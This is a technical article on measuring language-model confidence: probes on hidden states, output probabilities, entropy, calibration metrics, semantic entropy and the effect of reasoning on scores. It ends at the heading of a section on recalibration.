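# Probing language models for confidence: hidden states, output probabilities and Platt-style recalibration

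## What confidence, calibration and probing mean

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its confidence in an answer is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the answer is correct. A clinic with reliable confidence estimates could act on the high-scoring answers and pass the others to a doctor. The easiest estimate to obtain is the probability that the model computes for the answer it gives. A more elaborate one comes from a *probe*, a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activations inside the network to predict whether the answer is right. Several recent papers report that probes give better calibrated estimates, meaning estimates closer to the observed rate of correct answers. That result has two quite different explanations, and telling them apart requires attention to what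 each estimate measures.

### From the question to the answer

For example, *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) includes a prompt with a multiple-choice question about how nitrogen in the atmosphere can return directly to the lithosphere. The options are (A) lightning, (B) cellular respiration, (C) air pollution and (D) condensation, and the model must answer with only the letter.

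The model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each one. At every token position that vector starts a running sum, the *residual stream*. Each layer adds two more vectors to the sum: an attention output, which carries in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward output, which depends on that position alone. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step as

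$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the *hidden state*, the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models. One of them, Llama 2 7B, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. For a multiple-choice question, the relevant position is usually the last one in the prompt, because the model computes the first token of its answer from there.

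After the last layer $L$ the model normalizes the hidden state. In the version that *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) sets out, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. (Some models leave out the mean and the offset.) The division removes the vector's overall length, so nothing stored only in that length reaches the output. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and gets one raw score per token. These scores are the *logits*. Finally the softmax exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which yields probabilities that add up to 1:

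$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

Suppose the logits for the four letters are 4, 2, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by the total of 72.1 gives 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04. The model picks A, the correct answer, with a *maximum softmax probability* (MSP) of 0.76.

That figure depends on which tokens the softmax includes. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) applies the softmax to the option letters only, as above, while Plaut and colleagues apply it to the whole vocabulary. If the four letters hold 90% of the probability over the whole vocabulary, the same answer has an MSP of 0.68 under Plaut and colleagues' definition. Both numbers are called MSP in the literature.

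A researcher can look for confidence at three places along this path. The first is the hidden state, which consists of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, so the researcher has to train a probe to use them. The second is the output distribution, which provides the MSP without extra work when the model answers. The third is the model's own text, where the prompt can ask for a percentage and the model generates one token by token, like any other text. This *verbalized confidence* can differ greatly from how often the model is right. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which examines a model for forecasting questions, forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 came true 44% of the time.

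### Which event the number is about

The 0.76 in the example is the probability that the next token is the letter A, which is different from the probability that A is the correct answer. The two are close in this format because every option is a single token and exactly one option is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, expect them not to match when the model cannot see the options beforehand, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer and would split the probability between them. A token probability on an open-ended question mixes uncertainty about content with uncertainty about form, as Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) put it in *SCIURus*.

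A language model can give a false sentence a much higher probability than a true one. Azaria and Mitchell computed the probabilities that OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, gives to short statements. The true statement "H2O is water, which is essential for humans" got 6.64 × 10⁻¹⁶, while the false "Humans don't need water" got 2.65 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 400,000 times as much. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long sentences tend to get lower values, and rare words reduce the product further.

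Fine-tuning can also make a model less well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups answers by meaning before checking the probabilities. Base models, which have only had their initial training on text, were mostly well calibrated when they answered immediately, even if they were small and regardless of phrasing. Calibration could break down after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, or when the model reasoned step by step before answering mathematics questions.

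Papers also differ in which event they assign a probability to. Kadavath and colleagues define P(IK), short for "I know", as the probability that a model will answer a given question correctly when it samples its answer at random from its own distribution. P(IK) depends only on the question and the model, so it is defined before the model gives any answer. Their paper includes an odd case that Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed out to them, in which a model asked to name a composite integer up to 100 gets a P(IK) of about 0.75 just by picking integers at random. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier instead predicts whether a statement is true, no matter who wrote it. Comparing a probe with the MSP only makes sense if both predict the same event, namely that the one answer the model gave is correct.

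### Calibration and discrimination

A score has good *calibration* if its values match how often the answers are correct, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. It has good *discrimination* if correct answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the numerical scale. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose maximum softmax probability (MSP) is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The MSP ranks the answers perfectly, but its calibration is very poor because none of the answers scored 0.8 are correct.

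Ten invented answers, six of them correct, illustrate the usual metrics. The MSP column contains the model's own scores. The constant column gives every answer 0.60, the overall accuracy. The refitted column contains new scores chosen after checking which answers were correct, but keeps the order of the MSP scores.

| Answer | Correct? | MSP | Constant | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
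| 2 | yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 3 | yes | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | no | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | yes | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 6 | yes | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 7 | no | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 8 | yes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 9 | no | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 10 | no | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The five metrics come out as follows. Lower is better for all of them except AUROC.

| Metric | MSP | Constant | Refitted |
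|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Brier score | 0.204 | 0.240 | 0.163 |
| Log loss | 0.595 | 0.673 | 0.493 |
| AUROC | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| AURC | 0.189 | 0.400 | 0.189 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration alone. Answers are sorted into bins by score, and the ECE is the average absolute difference between a bin's mean score and its share of correct answers, weighted by bin size. With two bins of five, the MSP averages 0.92 in the upper bin, where four answers in five are correct, and 0.62 in the lower bin, where two in five are. The gaps are 0.12 and 0.22, so the ECE is 0.17. In the constant column, all ten answers have the same score and fall into one bin, where the gap is zero. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, which is fine with thousands of questions. With ten questions, each bin would hold one answer,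 and the MSP and the refitted score would both have an ECE of 0.35. Comparing ECE values across papers therefore requires checking how each paper binned its answers.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Answer 4, wrong at 0.90, contributes 0.81 to the sum, and answer 1 contributes 0.0004. *Log loss* is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. For answer 4 that is −ln 0.10, or 2.30. Log loss has no upper limit, and the same wrong answer scored at 0.999 would contribute 6.9, while a single answer can never add more than 1 to the Brier sum. Both metrics mix calibration with discrimination, so a better result on either metric can come from an improvement in only one of these properties. For example, the refitted column has a better Brier score than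 the MSP although it puts the answers in the same order.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the scale of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and the MSP ranks 20 of them correctly, giving an AUROC of 0.833. *AURC*, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average error rate as a user keeps more answers, starting with the most confident. Keeping one to ten answers gives error rates of 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 2/7, 1/4, 1/3 and 2/5, with a mean of 0.189. A constant score doesn't rank the answers, so the expected error rate is 0.4 however many the user keeps.

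Eusebi and colleagues warn that a score can have zero ECE and still give no help in deciding which answers to check, as the constant column shows. They therefore use AURC as their main metric. However, AURC gives the same value for the MSP and the refitted score, even though the refitted score is much more useful to someone who needs an actual probability.

Real models show the same split. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models from 2024 or earlier on five multiple-choice datasets and found most of them overconfident. Calibration error was not detectably correlated with accuracy (correlation −0.21, p = 0.47), while the AUROC of the MSP rose with accuracy (correlation 0.83). GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, had an average AUROC of 86%. Results were worse on complex scientific questions, where *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found across 20 models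 that instruction tuning pushes token probabilities to the extremes and leaves them largely uninformative about correctness.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

In its most common form a probe is a logistic regression on one hidden state:

$$\hat{c}(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ has one weight for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The researcher collects hidden states from many questions, labels each by whether the model answered correctly, and fits $w$ and $b$ to those labels. The language model's weights don't change. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study what each layer of a network contributes, well before anyone used them for confidence.

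If the probe does well, the property is decodable from the hidden state, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer to whether a particular object was present. From the hidden states, they could decode the colours and number of the other objects in the scene with near-perfect accuracy, although the question was not about those objects. So a successful correctness probe does not show that the model uses an internal estimate of its own reliability when it answers.

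It is also easy to overestimate what a probe's success implies about the output. Suppose a probe on the final hidden state finds the correct option on questions where the model picked a wrong one. It is tempting to conclude that the information got lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show why this does not follow. Let $Z$ be the correct option, $R$ the final hidden state, $S$ the logits of the options and $\hat{Z}$ the model's pick. Each of the last two is a function of the one before it, so

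$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat{Z})$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once the other quantity is known. The logits cannot contain more about the correct option than the hidden state does, but they may contain just as much and still produce a wrong answer.

Their counterexample has two options, 0 and 1, each correct half the time. The model always gives option 0 a logit of 0. It gives option 1 a logit of −2 when 0 is correct and −1 when 1 is correct. It therefore picks option 0 every time and is wrong on half the questions. A probe on the hidden state gets all of them right, and so does anybody who looks at the second logit. Beating the model's answer is thus a low bar. To show that the output lacks something, a probe has to beat a predictor that had a fair chance to learn from the logits. (The inequality applies to the last layer only. A hidden state from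 a middle layer does not determine the logits, because later layers bring in information from other positions.)

### The two founding papers

Kadavath and his colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models of up to 52 billion parameters could judge their own answers. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated without any correction. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer, then asked it in a new prompt whether that answer was true or false. The probability the model assigned to "True", which they named P(True), helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples.

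To estimate P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the network and trained it on 30 sampled answers per question. Its AUROC on held-out trivia questions was 0.864. When trained on trivia alone and tested on LAMBADA, a passage-completion task, its AUROC fell to 0.606 and its scores were uniformly too low. Training changed the entire network along with the new output, so this was not yet a probe in today's sense. Teplica and colleagues later kept the network frozen and trained a logistic classifier on the last layer's hidden state.

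A quick experiment in the 2022 paper is relevant to the comparison with probes. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models' multiple-choice probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing all logits by 2.5 largely corrected them on three evaluations. Most of the apparent loss of self-knowledge was therefore due to the scale of the logits.

Azaria and Mitchell used the hidden states of unmodified models to predict whether statements were true. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and animals, and fed them to OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B. They then trained a small feed-forward network on hidden states from five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not rely on learning the subject matter. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking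 OPT itself, with three or five labelled examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. Azaria and Mitchell concluded that the model internally represents whether a statement is true, and that this representation is very different from the probability of the sentence.

The first half of that conclusion needs qualifying. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that the classifier fails to generalise from affirmative statements to negated ones. The comparison with the output-based methods is also uneven, because the classifier learned from at least 4,600 labelled statements and those methods got at most five. Labels also helped set the cut-off for the classifier's scores. On 245 sentences written by OPT, the 28th-layer classifier reached 64% accuracy with the natural cut-off of 0.5. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of those sentences to choose a better cut-off, which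 averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the remaining sentences was 71%.

Two recent comparisons have the same imbalance, since they compare a classifier trained on correctness labels with a number taken straight from the model. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a linear probe applied just before the answer is far better calibrated than the percentage the model states, on four factual benchmarks and in two model families. The forecasting study finds an ECE of 0.044 for its probe and 0.093 for the stated probabilities. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also used labels to recalibrate output-based scores, through Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to a single score. Four of these scores then had ECEs between 0.016 and 0.037, generally lower than those of the probes, though a linear probe still had the best Brier score. Training a probe on labels does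 not guarantee good calibration either. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), the probes ranked medical statements well but had an average ECE of 0.341 before any correction.

The refitted column in the table of ten answers also does better than the MSP on ECE, Brier score and log loss. It adds no new information about any individual answer, and does better because whoever filled it in had seen the labels. So when a probe looks better calibrated than the output, the hidden state may hold information about correctness that the output score lacks, or the probe may only look better because it was fitted to labels and the raw score was not.

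## Reading confidence from the output distribution: top probability, entropy and shape

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is one number from a distribution over tens of thousands of tokens. A probe can therefore beat it by using information that is already in the rest of the distribution, such as a second token that is almost as probable as the first. To rule that out, a researcher needs to know which other scores can be computed from the output and what each one leaves out.

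### Four scores from one distribution

Sort the probabilities at one token position from largest to smallest, $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_V$, where $V$ is the number of tokens (or of answer options, if the softmax covers only those). The MSP is $p_1$, and the *top-two margin* is $p_1 - p_2$. The *logit entropy* uses the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Logit entropy is the entropy of the probabilities that the softmax computes from the logits. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and $\log V$ when all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary have the same probability. Natural logarithms give the entropy in nats. Some papers, including *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026), use base 2 and report it in bits, where one bit is 0.693 nats.

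The *mean token log-probability* is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, and it applies to answers of any length. For a one-letter answer, when the model picks its top token, it equals the logarithm of the MSP.

The question about nitrogen has logits of 4, 2, 2 and 1, which give an MSP of 0.76, a margin of 0.655, an entropy of 0.80 nats and a log-probability of −0.28.

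### How entropy depends on the logits

Write $z_i$ for the logits and $Z$ for the sum of their exponentials. Since $p_i = e^{z_i}/Z$, it follows that $-\log p_i = \log Z - z_i$. Averaging both sides over the model's own distribution gives

$$H = \log Z - \mathbb{E}[z]$$

For the four letters, $\log Z$ is 4.28 and the average logit is 3.48, which again gives 0.80.

Now multiply every logit by a constant $\beta$. Values above 1 sharpen the distribution and values below 1 flatten it. (Temperature scaling, which the next section covers, fits such a constant, and a later section describes "entropy neurons" that appear to adjust the sharpness inside the network.) The entropy becomes $\log Z - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[z]$, with $Z$ and the average both computed from the multiplied logits. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\beta$ is $\mathbb{E}[z]$, and the derivative of $\mathbb{E}[z]$ is the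 variance of $z$, so

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = \mathbb{E}[z] - \mathbb{E}[z] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z) = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

The variance for the four letters is 0.89, so raising $\beta$ from 1 to 1.1 should lower the entropy by about 0.09. It falls from 0.80 to 0.71, as predicted.

The variance weights each logit by its token's probability, so tokens with almost no probability hardly affect it, even when there are thousands of them with very low logits. It is small when one token has nearly all the probability or when the leading tokens have nearly equal logits. Two tokens with exactly equal logits stay equally likely whatever $\beta$ is. Sharpening lowers the entropy fastest when tokens with quite different logits share the probability.

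### What the top probability leaves open

With a large vocabulary, the MSP fixes the entropy only loosely. Call the MSP $m$. The uncertainty about the next token splits into two parts, whether it is the top token and, if not, which of the others it is:

$$H = h(m) + (1-m)\,H_{\text{rest}}, \qquad h(m) = -m\log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$$

$H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy among the other tokens. It is 0 if a single one of them has all the remaining probability, and $\log(V-1)$ if they share it evenly. For $m$ of at least 0.5 this means

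$$h(m) \;\le\; H \;\le\; h(m) + (1-m)\log(V-1)$$

When the MSP is below 0.5, the entropy can't reach the lower limit, because the second token would then have more probability than the first. With an MSP of 0.6 and 50,000 tokens, the entropy can be anywhere from 0.67 to 5.00 nats. With four options the upper limit drops to 1.11 nats, and with two options the MSP determines the entropy. Entropy can therefore add a lot of information to the MSP for a full-vocabulary distribution, less for a choice among four letters, and none for a true-or-false answer.

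Conversely, distributions with the same entropy can have very different MSPs. The table shows five invented distributions. Its last column is another kind of entropy, explained below.

| Distribution | MSP | Margin | Entropy (nats) | Rényi entropy, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| One at 0.935, the rest even over 1,000 others | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.690 | 0.134 |
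| Two tokens at 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.673 | 0.654 |
| One at 0.6, the rest even over 49,999 others | 0.600 | 0.600 | 5.001 | 1.022 |
| Five tokens at 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 1.544 | 1.492 |

The first two rows have practically the same entropy, but the first is a two-way tie and the second has a clear favourite. Sharpening to $\beta = 1.1$ leaves the tie at 0.69 nats but lowers the second distribution's entropy to 0.30. Flattening to $\beta = 0.9$ raises the second's to 1.49. Fine-tuning that makes all of a model's outputs slightly sharper can therefore reverse which of two questions has the higher entropy.

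A distribution with two large probabilities and little left over usually means there are two rival answers. Several middling probabilities are typical of an open question that the model can answer in many ways, or of one answer with many possible opening words. A dominant token with a long tail is common in ordinary text, where a line break or an unusual phrasing always has some small chance. Neither the shape nor the scores in the table depend on which tokens are involved, so they are the same for a tie between "Washington" and "Lincoln", which are different answers, and a tie between "Washington" and "George", which may only be different ways to begin the same answer.

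The last column belongs to a family named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^\alpha$$

The Rényi entropy approaches the ordinary entropy as $\alpha \to 1$ and $-\log m$, a rescaling of the MSP, as $\alpha \to \infty$. Large values of $\alpha$ give more weight to the top tokens, and small values give more weight to the tail. The two-way tie has an entropy of 0.69 at every order, whereas the distribution with 0.935 on top has an entropy of 4.40 at order ½ and 0.13 at order 2. Using two or three orders together therefore distinguishes shapes that have the same entropy at a single order.

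A researcher can also keep the $k$ largest probabilities themselves. If the top 20 tokens hold 99.9% of the probability in a vocabulary of 50,000, how the remaining 0.1% is spread can change the entropy by at most 0.011 nats, so the list describes the distribution almost completely. It also records which token each probability belongs to.

*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) condenses such a list into one number, the negative average log-probability of the top $k$ tokens. High values mean high confidence, even though a negative log-probability usually measures surprise. When one token has nearly all the probability, the other $k-1$ have very large negative log-probabilities, which raise the score. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses the same score and points out that it measures how peaked the distribution is and does not depend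 on which token the model sampled. The score equals $\log Z$ minus the unweighted average of the top $k$ logits. Entropy subtracts the probability-weighted average instead, so the unlikely tokens on the list affect it much less.

### The constant that the softmax removes

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential and their sum by $e^c$, which cancels. Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, as do logits of 30 and 28. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this discards evidence about the extent of the model's knowledge. They imagine one model trained on three examples of a question, with answers a, b and c, and another trained on 3,000 examples with the same three answers. Both models give each answer a third of the probability, although the second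 was trained on far more evidence. In their real example, Llama 2 is asked to name a president, and the most likely first name gets a probability of only 0.377. The model can name many presidents, so the low MSP does not indicate ignorance.

To recover the lost strength, they treat the $K$ largest logits as the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. Larger parameters concentrate it more tightly around one vector. From it they compute two numbers. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the expected entropy of a vector drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, and is high when several tokens are in contention. *Epistemic uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty from lack of knowledge, is

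$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k + 1)}$$

With $K = 2$, the logits 20 and 18 give an epistemic uncertainty of 0.050, and the logits 30 and 28 give 0.033. High aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty together are supposed to indicate that the model has learned several good answers, and the reverse that it has one suggestion but has learned little to support it. A token's reliability is 1 divided by the product of its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties, and the least reliable tokens determine the score of the whole response.

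On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this score had AUROCs between 69.7% and 79.8% across six Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. It beat entropy, the best competing score in every model, by 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points. Responses counted as correct based on an automatic measure of their similarity to reference answers.

The explanation is less convincing than the numbers. Ma and colleagues rewrite the ordinary training loss as an evidential loss plus terms that restrain the logits, and conclude that training makes the size of the logits meaningful. But the rewritten loss is the same function, so it has the same value for logits of 20 and 18 as for 30 and 28. Its gradient with respect to each logit is that token's probability, minus 1 for the token that actually came next. These gradients add up to zero over the vocabulary, so the loss never directly raises or lowers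 the constant shared by all the logits. The constant can still differ between prompts, because all the logits come from the same hidden state, but experiments would have to show whether it tracks the model's knowledge.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the constant either. The Dirichlet method's aleatoric term uses the ratio of the logits, so logits of 20 and 18 give 0.53 and 0.47, while softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. The improvement over entropy could come from this different measure of spread. Plaut and colleagues tested the largest logit alone on multiple-choice questions. It ranked correct answers above wrong ones less well than the MSP in 10 of 12 open models. In Llama 3 70B, its AUROC was 72.6%, compared with 81.7% for the MSP. Each question had only one right option, so the test doesn't cover the case the Dirichlet method was built for, in which many answers are good.

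Because $z_i = \log p_i + \log Z$, the only information the logits add to the probabilities is the single number $\log Z$. A cleaner test is therefore to give $\log Z$ to a predictor that already has the probabilities and see whether its predictions improve.

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the evidential idea to models whose logits are hidden. It reads Dirichlet parameters from the logits of a stand-in model. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) instead trains a student model to output Dirichlet parameters that match a teacher's predictive distribution. Its training objective gives the size of those parameters a meaning, which makes them a sounder basis for estimating uncertainty than the logits of a model trained only to predict the next token.

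### Option letters, first tokens and whole answers

Limiting the softmax to the option letters can hide the fact that the model was unlikely to answer with a letter. Suppose the letters A to D together have 5% of the full probability, and A alone has 4%. The limited softmax gives an MSP of 0.80, although the model would probably have written something else, perhaps "The". The total probability of the letters is therefore worth recording alongside the MSP. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* used this total to choose the prompt for each model. It also left a base version of Gemma 3 out of the experiment because the letters had negligible probability among the 20 tokens the software returned.

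For open answers, several candidates may share the first token. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, then 4, 42 and 49 all begin with the same token, and a high probability for it doesn't show which number will follow. An alternative is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this the maximum sequence probability and abbreviate it to MSP, which is also used for maximum softmax probability.

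Averaging the token log-probabilities removes the penalty that the product puts on long answers, and so does perplexity, the exponential of the negative average. But averaging can hide a single uncertain token. If a twenty-token answer has nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one, perhaps the crucial name, at 0.2, its average corresponds to 0.91 per token, so it looks slightly safer than an answer with every token at 0.9.

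*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compared these scores for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. On one benchmark, sequence probability and perplexity ranked the answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 61.8% and 62.8%, but their calibration differed greatly, with ECEs of 0.29 and 0.64. A fitted rescaling might remove this kind of difference.

Some summaries pick out the points in an answer where the model was least confident. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) compute two of these, the highest entropy at any token and the lowest top probability. They also compute the average entropy, the average entropy over the first 20 tokens, the average top-two margin and the average negative log-probability. None of the summaries they show results for had an AUROC above 0.70 at detecting that an earlier step in an arithmetic problem had been corrupted. A corrupted step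 is different from a wrong final answer, so this result doesn't establish how well the summaries predict correctness. The choice of summary doesn't always matter. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) scores a chain of reasoning by its least probable tokens alone, and the resulting rankings correlate at 0.983 with those from the mean log-probability of the full chain.

### Wording and meaning

None of these scores separates doubt about the answer from doubt about its wording. *Semantic entropy* does, at the cost of extra samples. As Welch and colleagues describe the method, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, the researcher samples several answers to the same question, and a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, groups those with the same meaning. The entropy is then computed over the groups:

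$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{g} P(g)\log P(g)$$

In the simplest version, $P(g)$ is the share of samples that fall into group $g$. Suppose ten samples contain "Washington" four times, "George Washington" three times, "It was Washington" twice and "Lincoln" once. The entropy over the four strings is 1.28 nats. Grouping the strings by meaning gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33 nats. The remaining 0.95 nats are uncertainty about how to phrase the same answer.

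An even simpler measure, *answer consistency*, is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer (0.9 in this example). *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* found it the best calibrated of four methods on long scientific answers, with ten samples per prompt. Answers to multiple-choice and arithmetic questions are easy to group, but open-ended answers would be harder.

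Agreement between samples can't reveal an error that the model repeats in every sample. In Ma and colleagues' comparison on TruthfulQA, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 49% to 54% for the three Llama 2 models, close to guessing, while plain token entropy reached 64% to 73%. TruthfulQA is built around popular errors, so it is a hard case for any score that rewards consistency, but the result shows that sampling isn't always the better choice.

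### After long reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, it writes hundreds or thousands of tokens before the answer token, and that text usually contains the conclusion. The answer token's probability may then measure little more than how likely the model is to repeat what it has just written.

Several papers track the answer's probability during reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer early. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) appends "The answer is (" after each step of a medical question and applies a softmax over the four answer letters. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) rescales the probability of the final answer so that 0 is its value without reasoning and 1 is its value after the full chain. For gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, most values on competition mathematics are near 0 or 1, so the answer appears abruptly,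 and the model keeps writing afterward. Gemma 4 26B often settled on its answer after 13–23% of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

Welch and colleagues measured how this affects confidence scores in models that answer questions about images. Their main metric is the *prediction rejection ratio*, which is 1 when a score ranks all correct answers above all wrong ones and 0 when it does no better than chance. They compared Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model prompted to reason first, and a version trained to reason.

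| Dataset | Score | Direct answer | Prompted reasoning | Trained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics) | Sequence probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| | Consistency | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | Sequence probability | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| | Consistency | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert questions) | Sequence probability | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
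| | Consistency | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | Sequence probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| | Consistency | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

On MathVista, the model trained to reason was more accurate than the direct model (80% versus 64%), but the probability of its answer no longer helped to find errors. Consistency improved on three datasets but fell on the pet photographs, where reasoning also lowered accuracy slightly, so the paper's description of consistency as robust is slightly overstated.

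Welch and colleagues propose that reasoning raises the probability of the chosen answer about equally whether it is right or wrong. To test this, they took 3,900 OK-VQA answers that also appeared in the model's reasoning, masked every mention there, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 of direct answering, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that stating the answer in the reasoning inflates its score. The MathVista result is harder to interpret because masking random tokens also damaged the ranking considerably.

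*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* found that text-only reasoning models differ in how they distribute probability after reasoning. gpt-oss and Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral, put nearly all of it on one letter. Distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 kept it spread out, and their calibration was as good as that of base models or better. The paper suggests that the DeepSeek and Qwen models weigh several options in their reasoning, but it couldn't test this without access to the training procedures. The Qwen result seems to conflict with the table above, where another Qwen3 model lost most of its ranking ability on three of four datasets. The two studies differ in model size, the use of images and what they measured, and any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

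Two more papers find that confidence scores computed over the reasoning itself are inflated. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), scores based on token log-probabilities stayed above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right. Agreement among five sampled answers varied more, from 0.14 to 0.75, but had an AUROC of only 0.547 at the first step. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) reports ECEs of 32.7% to 42.4% for standard scores over the full sequence. Counting the tokens at which two models strongly disagree about the next token reduced the ECE to 13.0%.

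A saturated score can still rank answers. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 look identical on a calibration plot, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 11.5, and a fitted curve could map them to quite different chances of being correct. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* states that a model with such extreme probabilities has lost all discriminative signal, but it judged the models by calibration rather than AUROC. The rejection ratios from the image models are stronger evidence because they depend only on the order of the answers. On MathVista, that order was close to random after trained reasoning, so no rescaling of the score could have repaired it.

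## Recalibrating the output score: Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

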